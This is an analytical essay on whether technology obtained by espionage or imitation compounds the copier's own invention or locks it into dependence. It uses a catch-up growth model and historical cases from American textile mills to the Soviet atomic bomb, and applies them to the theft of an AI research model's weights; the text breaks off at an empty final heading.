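# Does Copied Technology Compound or Lock In Dependence? The Historical Evidence and What It Suggests About a Stolen Research AI

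## What it means for a copied technology to compound

Countries and firms have often obtained a rival's technology through espionage, illegal purchase, imitation or reverse engineering (studying a finished product to work out how it was made). Some later led the field they had entered by copying, and Japanese and South Korean electronics makers are the usual examples. Others, such as Soviet computer makers, copied for decades and stayed behind. Historians and economists have drawn opposite lessons from this record, and their disagreement matters to any government deciding how much to spend on guarding technology.

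Copied technology is technology that one party obtains from another's work, lawfully or not, by theft, cloning, reverse engineering or imitation. The frontier is the best technology in use anywhere at a given time, and the lag is how long the copier takes to reach a level of technology after the leader has reached it. A copy compounds when it raises the copier's own later rate of invention, so that the gain lasts or grows. It locks in dependence when the copier keeps needing more copies or foreign supplies and invents no faster than before. Both outcomes can begin with the same jump toward the frontier, so the first few years after a theft give little evidence of which will follow.

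The weights of an AI model are a file of learned numbers that can be run as a working system with suitable software and chips. If that system can do a large part of the work of AI researchers, a thief who copies the file gains a researcher, whereas earlier thieves gained a design or a product. This possibility is why people now ask whether copied AI would compound or lock in dependence. How far the historical record applies to such a theft depends on what copying changes in the copier.

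### What a copier can take

A spy may bring home a design, such as drawings, formulae or source code. A front company may buy a finished product to use, dismantle or clone. A clone is a product that behaves like another maker's and often runs the same software. A smuggler may deliver a production tool, such as a machine that cuts metal more precisely than any in the copier's own factories. An engineer who changes employers brings know-how to the new one.

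The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) ranked 17 channels of technology transfer by how much they give away. A task force of American industrialists and officials wrote it for the Pentagon about exports to the Communist countries, which the United States and its allies restricted through a committee called CoCom. The top five channels all involve active help from people who know the work: ready-to-run factories, licences with extensive teaching, joint ventures, continuing technical exchange, and training. Engineering documents rank seventh, production equipment without the accompanying know-how eleventh, and finished products without operating and maintenance data fourteenth. The task force reported that reverse engineering is "rarely an effective technique" for discovering current design and manufacturing methods. It worried more about what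 it called "keystone equipment", the one unusual machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line, because a country with a developed industry could use it to multiply output quickly.

The task force called the ranking arbitrary. The people who produced it came largely from companies that found export licensing slow and frustrating, and a finding that product sales transfer little technology served their interests. Still, the task force's subcommittees on airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors agreed closely on the order. The most effective channels require a willing teacher, so a thief who cannot recruit people is limited to the less effective ones.

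People rank above documents because they carry tacit knowledge, which Collins (2001) defines as knowledge that scientists can pass on by personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. The sociologist Harry Collins encountered it in the early 1970s while studying laboratories that were trying to reproduce a new gas laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that anybody who had built one of the early type could build another in a few days. The journals described the laser well, yet nobody who worked from the articles alone could make it fire, as Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The circuit diagram showed a lead running from a large capacitor to the upper electrode, but did not show that the lead had to be short. Builders who had visited a working laser used a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Those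 who had only the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the longer lead had too much inductance (opposition to a sudden change of current) for the laser to work.

The copier's own abilities matter as much as the completeness of what it takes. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, use the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use, and they trace that ability mainly to what the firm already knows. American farming supplies a plain example. The economists Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, observed that better-educated farmers took up profitable new methods earlier, because they could make sense of the technical literature and tell promising ideas from poor ones. A farmer with less schooling, to whom the same bulletins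 meant little, sensibly waited until his educated friends had tried the method with success. (Nelson and Phelps conceded that part of the pattern may come from prosperous families, which produce both schooling and a taste for new methods.)

A firm develops much of its ability to use other people's inventions by doing its own research. Cohen and Levinthal argue that this research both produces new inventions and maintains that ability. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may eventually fail to notice which outside inventions are worth taking, a condition they call lockout.

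### A model of catching up

Nelson and Phelps turned the farmers into an equation. In their model, technology in use improves in proportion to the gap between what is known and what is in use, at a speed that depends on education. Their followers invent nothing. Benhabib and Spiegel (1994), in *The role of human capital in economic development*, adapted the model to countries by making the leading country's technology the frontier and by giving every country an invention rate of its own. They measure technology by total factor productivity, which is output that the amounts of labour and capital in use do not explain. With A for the copier's level of technology and T for the frontier, the rule is

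dA/dt = gA + c(T − A)

Here gA is the copier's own invention and c(T − A) is imitation, which closes a fraction c of the gap each year. The frontier grows at rate r. Dividing through by T gives a rule for the copier's share of the frontier, s = A/T:

ds/dt = c − (c + r − g)s

The share stops changing when the right-hand side is zero, at s = c/(c + r − g), and any deviation from that value decays at the rate c + r − g.

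If c = 9%, r = 10% and g = 4% a year, the share settles at 0.09/0.15, or 60%. These are round numbers that don't describe any particular country. The copier then grows at 10% a year, as fast as the leader, with 4 points coming from its own invention and 6 from imitation. It stays about 5.1 years behind.

Now suppose that a theft lifts the copier overnight to 90% of the frontier and changes nothing else. The lag drops to about a year. But little remains to imitate, so imitation now adds 1 point of growth instead of 6, while the frontier keeps moving. The copier's gain over its old 60% position decays at 15% a year, so half of it is gone after 4.6 years. The copier keeps what it stole and its technology continues to improve, but it falls back relative to the leader. If it repeats the theft every five years, it moves between 90% and 74% of the frontier for as long as the thefts succeed. It may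 look formidable during that time, but g is unchanged.

If a theft also raises g to 8%, the share instead settles at 0.09/0.11, or 82%, about two years behind the leader. This counts as compounding, even though the copier never takes the lead. A stolen research AI is worrying mainly because it could raise g.

Copying can also lower g, for instance if the copier breaks up its design teams or assigns them all to reproduce the rival's next product. With g at zero, the share settles at 0.09/0.19, or 47%. The copier stays ahead of its no-theft path for 6.4 years and is worse off after that. Six years ahead may be worth having, for instance in an arms race, so a theft that ends in dependence can still be rational. If Cohen and Levinthal are right about lockout, 47% is too high, because a copier that gives up research also gets worse at copying. If c also falls to 5%, the share settles at 33%.

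A copier may let its own invention lapse because imitation and invention draw on the same skilled people, as Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) argue in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*. In a simple version of their model, a copier does best by putting all of these people on imitation while it is far behind the frontier, then moving them all to invention once it is close. With the rates used here, the switch comes at 69% of the frontier. A copier at 60% therefore has reason to neglect invention even before any theft. If a theft lifts it to 90%, it has reason to take up invention, unless it expects to keep stealing.

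If g exceeds r, the share reaches 100% in a finite time instead of settling below it. The imitation term then drops out because the copier has nobody ahead to imitate. With g at 12%, a copier that starts from 90% catches the leader in about 4.3 years, and one that starts from 60%, without a theft, takes about 12.5. The former leader then becomes the follower and can copy in turn. Skill at imitation alone cannot produce this result. If g is below r, a higher c brings the copier closer to the frontier but never past it.

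The same lag in years can correspond to gaps of different sizes. If r doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the copier still trails by 5.1 years, but its share falls from 60% to 36%.

Nelson and Phelps called their models "excessively simple", and one simplification overstates the copier's prospects. It assumes that the further behind the copier is, the faster it gains from imitation, however weak its engineers are. Benhabib and Spiegel therefore also tried a version in which distance from the frontier hampers copying, with growth of g + c(1 − A/T). With the same numbers, the copier settles at 33% of the frontier instead of 60%, and with g at zero its share falls toward zero. Their data on 84 countries supported this version over the first. Of the 27 countries it classed as too poorly schooled in 1960 to keep pace with the United States, 22 did fall further behind over the next 35 years,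 although Benhabib and Spiegel did not count this as a formal test.

### Judging a case

Whether a copy helped or hurt depends on what the copier would have achieved without it. Comparing the copier before and after the copy is a poor substitute for that counterfactual. In the model, a theft that lifts the copier to 90% and leaves g unchanged immediately cuts its growth from 10% a year to 5%, because the copier already has most of what it used to imitate. Someone who saw only the growth figures would conclude that the theft had badly hurt the copier. Even when the theft doubles g, growth initially falls to 9%.

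It is just as easy to give theft too much credit. A country has most reason to steal when it is unusually far behind, such as after a war, which is also when it would recover fastest unaided. A copier set back to 40% of the frontier grows at 17.5% a year through its own invention and ordinary imitation alone, and a spy ring active in those years would probably get credit for the recovery.

In its advice on exports, the Defense Science Board task force distinguished two cases. Where the United States and the receiving country were on the same path of small improvements, it wanted officials to weigh the receiver's immediate gain against what the receiver would eventually achieve through its own efforts and the general spread of knowledge. Where the United States had made a leap, it wanted them to protect every key element. The task force was forecasting the receiver's progress, using its recent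 pace as a guide. A historian has to estimate how the copier would have progressed without the copy, using evidence such as a domestic design already under way when the copy arrived, or a similar industry that received no copies. The estimate should include what the copier's engineers would have done with the time they spent copying, and any licence the copier could have bought.

Famous cases are a biased sample. A theft tends to enter the histories because the copier built something remarkable or because somebody got caught. The histories therefore tend to miss copies that nobody could use, which raises the apparent success rate, and copies that worked but were never detected, which lowers it. Nobody knows how large either effect is, but the distortion could be large. If 10 of 100 thefts compound, and 8 of those 10 become famous along with 9 of the other 90, then nearly half of the famous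 cases (8 of 17) are successes, although the true rate is one in ten.

Comparisons can also be biased because firms choose whether to copy. Cohen and Levinthal argue that a firm with strong engineers is better at seeing what is worth taking, but such a firm would probably have done well without taking it. Comparing it with weaker firms that stole nothing credits the theft with what the engineers would have achieved anyway. A single well-documented case can still show how copying affected a design bureau, such as whether it lost its staff or trained new ones on the copied machine. Studies that follow a whole set of plants or industries, including those where the copy failed, give better evidence of how often copying compounds.

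## The view that copying compounds

Several countries that industrialised late grew faster, once they had started, than Britain had. In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Gerschenkron (1962) attributed much of this speed to borrowed technology. A latecomer can take over techniques that others have already paid to invent, test and correct. It can also equip new plants with the latest machinery while firms in the older industrial country keep using the machinery they already have. He gave the example of iron, where German blast furnaces soon surpassed British ones, and by the early twentieth century southern Russia, which was poorer still, was overtaking Germany in furnace equipment.

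Gerschenkron's essay remains standard reading in political economy, as Fishlow noted in *Alexander Gerschenkron* (2003). Gerschenkron thought latecomers needed more than backwardness to succeed. They lacked capital and experienced businessmen, and those that succeeded found substitutes, such as investment banks in Germany and the state in Russia. He also thought borrowing worked badly where production required very special skills. Most backward countries were slow to start making modern machine tools, although he excepted the United States.

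Any follower with a lot to imitate grows quickly for a while, so fast growth alone doesn't show that copying compounds. People who expect it to compound need to explain how copying makes the copier more inventive.

### From a copy to an invention

Suppose a firm obtains a rival's new machine. Its engineers now know that such a machine is possible, which settles any argument about whether to fund one. They also know which design worked, so they can skip the inventor's failures. If the inventor built eight prototypes at 50 engineer-years each before one succeeded, and the copiers need 50 engineer-years to rebuild that one and another 50 to work out what they cannot see by looking at it, they have saved 300. That would pay for six prototypes of their own. (The figures are made up.)

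Rebuilding the machine also trains people. Engineers who struggle to make a foreign design run have to learn why many of its parts are the way they are, and they need the same knowledge to improve it. Once the copies sell, the income pays for more engineers and for experiments no lender would have funded. The firm can then assign its best people to the next machine, since it did not have to invent this one.

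This sequence can stop partway. The copier gains a one-time advance from knowing that the machine works and having a shorter search. Its rate of invention rises only if it spends the saved time and the income on new designs, and if its engineers have learned why the machine works as well as how to reproduce it. Optimists point to South Korean and Taiwanese electronics firms as modern examples. Even they don't treat this outcome as automatic. *The intellectual roots of latecomer industrial development* (2006), for example, builds on Gerschenkron and emphasizes what the latecomer country itself does.

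### British machines in American mills

The founding example is the early United States. Ben-Atar's *Trade Secrets* (2004) describes how American officials, voluntary associations and private citizens encouraged people to smuggle in European inventions and artisans. Klein's *The Spies Who Launched America's Industrial Revolution* (2019) quotes his conclusion that the country became the world's industrial leader "by illicitly appropriating mechanical and scientific innovations from Europe".

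Britain had tried to prevent this. According to a history published by Grove Atlantic, a 1719 law forbade craftsmen to emigrate to rival countries, and the government's main worry then was losing iron founders and watchmakers. Later laws covered textile machinery and the people who could build it. In BackStory's *Piracy and Progress*, Ben-Atar says an artisan who emigrated faced a £200 fine and a year in prison, and that the fine was £500 in textiles. Emigrating carried heavier penalties than exporting machinery. Garmon, in *Economic Independence and the Encouragement of Manufactures*, explains that manufacturers often built machines from experience instead of drawings, so a skilled worker was a foreigner's best source for a design.

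The laws often failed to stop workers and machines from leaving. Workers travelled under false names, and smugglers took machines apart and labelled them as farm equipment, or sent them through Ireland, where the rules were looser. Six government departments shared enforcement and disagreed about who counted as an artisan. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977), a study of Board of Trade records, found that the policy became more contradictory and harder to enforce over time. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the MP Joseph Hume told the House of Commons in 1825 that customs officers could hardly tell a banned machine from a permitted one. Hansard also records a speaker complaining in 1843 that the ban covered old and clumsy machines but omitted the new and valuable ones.

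The ban on exporting machines may have pushed foreigners toward a better way of copying, which was hiring skilled workers. In 1826, Manchester machine-makers petitioned Parliament about foreigners who had come to the town to hire artisans, according to Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*. According to the petition, the foreigners said they would stop if they could buy machines instead. The petitioners wanted to sell machines, so they had a reason to repeat this, but it fits the Defense Science Board's later ranking, in which people transfer far more technology than equipment does.

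Two cases show the difference between importing machines and gaining a worker trained in the technology. An English merchant named Benjamin Phillips sent a set of cotton machines to Philadelphia in crates marked as Wedgwood china. Phillips died, and according to Ben-Atar in BackStory, nobody in Philadelphia knew how to assemble them. Samuel Slater arrived in America in 1789 after posing as a farmhand to get out of Britain, according to History News Network's *America's History of Industrial Espionage*. He had served his apprenticeship under a partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-frame spun continuously and made stronger yarn than the spinning jenny. He had read in a newspaper notice that Pennsylvania's legislature was offering £100 for a carding machine, which prepares cotton for spinning.

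Slater first worked for a company in New York, whose machines he judged "not worth using". He then wrote to Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, who offered him the first six months' profits if he would build and maintain better machines. Garmon cites an estimate that only fifteen spinning mills were running in the country in 1808, and that half of them belonged to Slater, his partners or his former employees. This estimate is the best evidence in the story for the training step, because it shows that people who learned the technology from Slater later ran their own mills.

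Francis Lowell, a wealthy Bostonian, toured factories in Scotland and Manchester in the early nineteenth century. He supposedly wrote notes at night, though Ben-Atar does not vouch for this. After Lowell's early death, his partners built the mill town of Lowell, Massachusetts, in the 1820s, and within a few decades it was producing cheap cloth as fast as its British competitors.

By 1794, five years after Slater's arrival, a New York cotton mill was spinning on improved versions of Arkwright's machines, but the improvements may well have come over with the dozen or more Manchester workmen it employed. Henry Wansey, an English cloth manufacturer who visited that year, reported that all the machinery had been "made on the spot from models brought from England and Scotland". The looms had a new kind of shuttle that he had only recently installed in his own works. He thought the cloth much inferior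 to English cloth, though he was a competitor. Ring spinning, a faster way of twisting and winding yarn, is a clearer case of American improvement. John Thorp of Rhode Island patented it in 1828, and mills around the world, including British ones, eventually adopted it. If it was the first important American advance on the British machines, going from copying to leading took about forty years.

People who cite Slater as an example tend to overlook how unusual his success was. Garmon calls it one of the few profitable technology transfers of the period. A Pennsylvania society sent an agent to England to make models of factory equipment, but he had to flee to France without them, and the society's factory burned down in 1790. The Society for Establishing Useful Manufactures, through which Alexander Hamilton hoped to create a national factory, abandoned its works in 1796. Garmon blames mismanagement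 and a habit of imitating British methods without adapting them to a country of farmers. Slater did adapt them, for instance by hiring whole families.

It is also hard to say how much the organised smuggling added. More than 100,000 people left Ulster for the United States between 1783 and 1812, many of them skilled textile workers, so much British know-how would have crossed the Atlantic even without American recruiting. Gerschenkron himself observed that no country challenged England's lead in cotton output during the nineteenth century. American industrial leadership came later and rested largely on other industries. The textile case supports the claim that a copier can become an inventor, but Ben-Atar's stronger claim, that copying is how the United States came to lead, needs evidence about what the country would have done without copying.

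The mathematician Charles Babbage opposed the British ban on different grounds. In *On the Exportation of Machinery*, he wrote that its defenders relied too much on keeping new inventions secret and took "much too limited a view" of the improvements still to come. If he was right, any smuggled machine would soon be out of date, and a leading country would gain more by freeing its machine-makers to invent than by guarding what they had already built.

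### A stolen researcher

Slater was worth more than the crates in Philadelphia because he could build the machines and teach others to build them. An AI system that could do AI research would resemble Slater more than the crates, and a thief could run as many copies as the available chips allowed. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes this risk central to his case for securing AI laboratories. He thinks the theft of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would not help China much without the recipe for making it. He worries most about China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating pace. China could then start its own explosion even if it had been "way behind", and any American lead would vanish.

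On this account, the copier can skip most of the steps between copying and inventing, such as training engineers for years and waiting for revenue, because the stolen AI does the inventing. The copier still needs chips to run the AI and test its ideas, and the leader has the same AI and will soon have a better one. Aschenbrenner replies that China may be able to build data centres faster than the United States, in which case equal models might be enough for China to win. He also expects a thief to benefit greatly from algorithmic secrets, the methods behind a model, which he considers equivalent to having at least ten times the computing power. His conclusion that the lead would vanish depends heavily on the claim about building speed.

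*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, works through such a theft month by month with a less favourable assumption about chips. In mid-2026 the fictional Chinese project, DeepCent, is about six months behind the fictional American leader, OpenBrain. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. OpenBrain still has twice DeepCent's computing power, and DeepCent's chips are a mix that works poorly together, a problem Agent-2 helps to fix within a month or so. By August DeepCent is two months behind. Its AIs multiply its research pace by 10, while OpenBrain's newer ones multiply theirs by 25, and overall it moves at half OpenBrain's speed, mainly for lack of computing power. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the gap in AI capability is by then more likely to lengthen than to shorten, and in October DeepCent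 is still two months behind.

After the theft, DeepCent's lag falls from six months to two, but DeepCent is further behind when the lag is measured in months of research at the unaided human pace. In the first half of 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic work about 50% faster, so a six-month lag equals about nine months of unaided research. The speedup rises from 10 times in June 2027 to 25 times in August, so a two-month lag equals 20 to 50 months.

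DeepCent has probably still gained from the theft. Before February its weaker models were making it fall behind on algorithms, and afterwards it has AIs that multiply its research tenfold. But AI 2027 has no branch in which the theft fails, so it doesn't show where DeepCent would otherwise have been. Russian spies in the scenario also steal algorithmic secrets but get little use out of them because Russia has no serious AI project of its own, which agrees with Cohen and Levinthal. All of this is informed guesswork. AI 2027 says the pace of events in 2027 could be up to about five times faster or slower.

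### What has to rise

This view is right only if copying raises the copier's own rate of invention. Running smuggled frames at full speed in an American mill would not show this, but Thorp's invention of ring spinning might, if the mills that grew out of copying trained the mechanics who made such inventions possible.

A research AI may speed up the copier without bringing it closer to the leader, because the leader speeds up too. The copier in the earlier example settled at 60% of the frontier. If a research AI makes the frontier grow ten times as fast, a copier without the AI falls to about 9%. If the copier steals the AI and its own invention also speeds up tenfold, it settles at 13%. The theft has compounded, yet the copier is much further from the frontier than before anyone had such an AI. If the AI speeds up imitation tenfold as well, the copier gets back to 60% and is now only about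 six months behind.

The technology a thief gains at the moment of theft may matter less than the research that follows. Anthropic, an American AI company that supports export controls on chips, says Chinese laboratories are "not far behind" on model intelligence but that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power. If that is accurate, a stolen model would close a fairly small gap on the first day, and nearly all of its value would lie in how much research the thief could do with it on the available chips.

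## The view that copying locks in dependence

Suppose a computer maker releases a new model every four years. A rival buys each one on the day it goes on sale and needs six years to build a working copy. It finishes copying the year-0 model in year 6, two years after the leader released the next one. If the rival's only design team then starts on that year-4 model, it finishes in year 12, eight years after the original went on sale. A second team could start in year 4 and finish in year 10, which would bring the lag back to six years, but more teams could not shorten it further. After thirty years of faultless copying, the rival would still be at least six years behind. If performance doubles every two years, six years of progress is an eightfold improvement.

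The rival can shorten the lag by copying faster or by stealing designs before launch. A spy who delivers the drawings two years early cuts the lag from six years to four. To draw level by theft, the rival would need the drawings six years early, when the leader has probably not settled on a design. It can overtake only by improving on what it copies. The arithmetic therefore applies to a copier that adds nothing of its own, and people who expect dependence have to explain why a copier would continue to add nothing.

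### Why a copier keeps copying

One reason is compatibility. A clone is attractive because it runs programs that the leader's customers have already written. The copier's own customers then write more programs for it and train their staff on it. When the leader changes its design, the copier has to follow or lose the supply of new software. An incompatible domestic design struggles to find buyers even if it is better. Soviet computer makers, who cloned IBM and DEC machines, are the usual example.

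In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) describes the general process, which he credits to Brian Arthur and Paul David. The more people adopt a technology, the more experience and research improve it, while its rivals stagnate. A domestic design that loses to a clone only because it lacks software may end up worse in every other way too. But the copier gets a library of programs that might have taken it decades to write.

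Copying can also erode engineers' ability to make design choices. A designer constantly decides between materials, layouts and suppliers. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (International Security), stress how much of this rests on judgment that engineers cannot put into words. Some choices have a deep reason, while others reflect an accident, such as which parts were available that year. People who weren't involved may be unable to tell which is which, so a careful copier reproduces both. The copier's engineers get no practice in making these decisions, and once the older engineers who designed their own machines have retired, nobody can teach the rest.

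Disuse alone can destroy a skill. In the 1990s and again in 2005, the United States failed to remake Fogbank, a material used in its own nuclear warheads. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew how to make the material had retired or left. Gilli and Gilli report that success took ten years and more than $90 million. But nobody had been copying Fogbank, so the case doesn't establish that copying leaves skills unused. Optimists think engineers who copy a design learn the reasons behind it by struggling to make it work. Copying probably leaves skills unused in some cases and builds them in others, depending on whether managers let their engineers depart from the original.

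The third reason is that a finished product may give few clues to how its most difficult parts were made. Measuring every panel of a dismantled stealth aircraft does not teach a factory how to set every screw flush, and three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil the aircraft's concealment from radar. A copier that cannot make a part has to keep buying it, as China has bought Russian engines for its fighters, and the supplier can stop selling.

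### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli argue that an industrial country could once copy the best foreign weapons quickly, but that weapons have since become too complex for this. They say imitation is worthwhile only if the copier can easily acquire the necessary skills and factories, and if the inventor's know-how spreads before the weapon becomes obsolete.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. A thousandfold increase in parts means about a million times as many pairs that could interfere, although most pairs never interact. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22, an American stealth fighter, runs on 1.7 million. Know-how has also spread across large organisations. Samuel Slater could carry the essentials of a spinning mill in his head, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a newer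 American fighter, so a defector could bring only a fraction of their knowledge.

Gilli and Gilli compare two attempts at copying. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so fast and heavily armed that it made all others obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships. The German navy had known of the concept since 1903 but ignored it, and its chief, Alfred von Tirpitz, had obstructed research on the turbines such a ship needed. Germany still matched the Dreadnought within three to five years, partly because the steelmaker Krupp and German chemical firms already had skills the navy could use.

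China started work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had help from Russia and Israel, and access to the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft shot down over Serbia. Between 2007 and 2011, its hackers gained access to about fifty terabytes of Pentagon data, including stealth fighter designs. China commissioned the fighter, the J-20, in 2017, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and probably software.

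However, they measure the two periods from different starting points. They count Germany's years from the appearance of the Dreadnought, but China's from the start of its own programme, well before the F-22 entered service in 2005. Counted from 2005, China had taken twelve years instead of twenty, and in their judgment it still had not drawn level. The contrast with Germany is then smaller than they claim, but still large. The J-20 also took about as long to develop as the F-22, roughly twenty years. They put the saving per aircraft at 14 to 20%, although the prices they quote ($100 million to $120 million against $143 million) imply 16 to 30%.

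China may have been slow because its aircraft industry was weak. By the 1990s, it had built only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Two other cases suggest that complexity also matters. Japan, then a leader in high technology and a longstanding partner of American weapons makers, based its F-2 fighter on the American F-16. The F-2 was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much to produce. In 2017, six years after F-22 production stopped, the US Air Force was told that restarting it would cost $10 billion.

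Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), accepted that the argument holds for very advanced systems but objected that many of the technologies that spread between countries, such as cruise missiles, are much easier to master. Gilli and Gilli dispute that a rising power can catch up at a fraction of the leader's cost and time, but they do not claim that China is bound to fail.

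### Rebuilding the atomic bomb

If copying a fighter can take about as long as inventing one, the reason may be the skills that a copier has to develop for itself. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) looked for such skills in the history of the bomb and in interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories.

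The physicists who planned the first bomb expected the hard part to be producing the plutonium or uranium. In 1942 the first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory called for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later its technical staff numbered around 3,000, many of them solving engineering problems that nobody had foreseen.

Britain then tried to copy the result. More than twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped to write a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. But none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not corrode. The blocks of explosive meant to focus the blast inward shrank unevenly in their moulds, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The British also changed the design because they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon.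 The project took five years, from 1947 to 1952, while the original took three and the Soviet Union, working from a stolen description, took four.

MacKenzie and Spinardi see "no reason in principle" why re-creating tacit knowledge should be easier than creating it. Someone copying a technology can duplicate its documents but has to relearn the unwritten skills through trial and error. In their chronology, France also took five years, from 1955 to 1960, even though it copied nobody's design as far as they could find. The comparison is imperfect because France started later, when more information was public.

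These totals also include the time needed to produce plutonium, which depends on money and industry as much as on design skill. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that newcomers can learn from earlier projects how hard the task is, that some of the skills can come from civilian nuclear power or other weapons work, and that there may be simpler routes to a crude bomb. They also acknowledge that the first test by each of the later nuclear powers seems to have succeeded, which counts against the idea that bomb-making depends heavily on local skills. By contrast, Livermore, a second American laboratory with access to Los Alamos's documents, deliberately tried a new design, and its first two tests failed in 1953. A copier that follows a proven design may save little time but still avoid an expensive failure.

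### What the view must show

Slow copying does not prove dependence, and it may even be evidence against it. If the British had to redevelop nearly every skill, they had those skills when they finished, and they tested a hydrogen bomb five years later. Dependence is more likely where copying takes up engineers' time without teaching them much.

In Benhabib and Spiegel's model, a copier can trail by a fixed number of years and still invent things of its own, so a constant lag doesn't establish dependence. The view that copying locks in dependence is right only if the copier's own rate of invention is no higher than the same engineers would have achieved without the copy.

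Evidence that copying locks in dependence would include copiers cancelling their own designs, or a tenth copy that follows the original as closely as the first did and takes just as long to make. Evidence against it would be copies that depart further from the original each time, until the copier releases a product that isn't based on a foreign one.

### Stolen weights as a snapshot

A thief who steals an AI model's weights and has suitable chips and software has nothing to rebuild. The lag therefore starts near zero and grows until the next theft. With one successful theft a year, the thief's model is six months old on average and a year old just before each new theft. To limit the lag, the thief has to keep succeeding. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post labelled as hastily written, Banerjee notes that laboratories would tighten security after a theft, so an attacker might have only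 one chance. However, Banerjee would not be surprised if there were many.

Training the next model is a separate problem. According to Banerjee, stolen weights reveal the model's architecture (how its calculations are arranged) "but not much else". They do not come with the data, the training methods or a record of the experiments that failed. Banerjee allows an exception if the developer trained the model on its internal documents, because the thief could then question the model about them. Banerjee also suspects that anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the methods too.

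Stolen methods can mislead the thief. Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, knew the American ideas of the 1940s for a hydrogen bomb. Within months of President Truman's decision to build the bomb, American scientists had found that nearly all the important ideas were wrong, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The physicist Hans Bethe wrote that a Soviet programme based on them "must have led to the same failure". The Soviet Union nevertheless soon had a hydrogen bomb, so its physicists either worked out a design themselves or had another source. Stolen model weights carry less of this risk because the thief can run the model and see whether it works.

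Banerjee thinks stolen weights have limited commercial value, especially if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the best ones. But Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. If such a model made research five times faster, for example, a lagging country that stole it could get the same speedup, which would make it much easier to leap ahead.

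A stolen research AI would age differently from a stolen fighter design. It would fall behind the leader's newer models but would still do research as well as on the day of the theft. The thief would remain dependent only if it failed to turn faster research into a better model of its own. It might have too few chips for the experiments or too little experience in training large models, or its managers might stop training models and wait for the next theft. If the thief does use the stolen model to build a successor that is better at research, its rate of invention has risen, and the case for dependence fails.

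## The Soviet atomic bomb: was information what the copier lacked?

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb that copied an American one. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945, more than four years earlier, so the country must also have lacked something that no description could supply.

An atomic bomb gets its energy from a chain reaction in plutonium or uranium-235. Uranium-235 is a small part of natural uranium, and separating it from the rest, called enrichment, takes enormous factories. Nuclear reactors make plutonium from uranium. In the American plutonium bomb, explosives arranged around a ball of plutonium squeezed it inward, a method called implosion.

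Two physicists at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, each gave Moscow the implosion design. Receiving it from two sources made an American trick less likely. Other spies supplied plans of the enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a speck of uranium-235. In *Spies* (2009), the historians Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev put the total at about 10,000 pages of technical material. Fuchs also reported that plutonium atoms often split spontaneously, which rules out using plutonium in the simplest kind of bomb, a gun that fires one piece of the material into another. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to measure, so they might otherwise have wasted time on a plutonium gun.

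Some of the information the Soviet project needed was public. Five days after bombing Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb's development from which Soviet engineers could learn what problems lay ahead.

### From the spies to the scientists

Earlier intelligence had achieved little. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the leading Western historian of the Soviet bomb describes a 1941 British report that judged a bomb feasible and reached Moscow that October through the spy John Cairncross. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap, so nobody acted on it. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later ran the Soviet project, first saw the report about a year later and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists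 had thought. Yet in May 1945 he and Beria were asking for only 400 more people for his laboratory. Stalin made the bomb his top priority two weeks after Hiroshima.

Soviet physicists could understand what the spies sent because they had worked on the same problem. Before Germany invaded in June 1941, Yakov Zel'dovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of material. They started from an article that Rudolf Peierls had published openly in Britain. Peierls's own work building on that article had led to the British report.

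Kurchatov hid the intelligence from most of his scientists. He passed on results without naming the source, and his colleagues credited his intuition or assumed that another secret team existed. The scientists then had to redo the work behind those results. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Khariton, the chief designer, knew about some of the intelligence, but his team checked everything in case Fuchs's description was unreliable. Khariton later told Holloway that they copied the American design because they were under pressure to work quickly. They were also afraid, and a story went round that Beria had a list of the scientists he would execute if the test failed. Holloway doubts the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists saw their position.

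### How much time the spies saved

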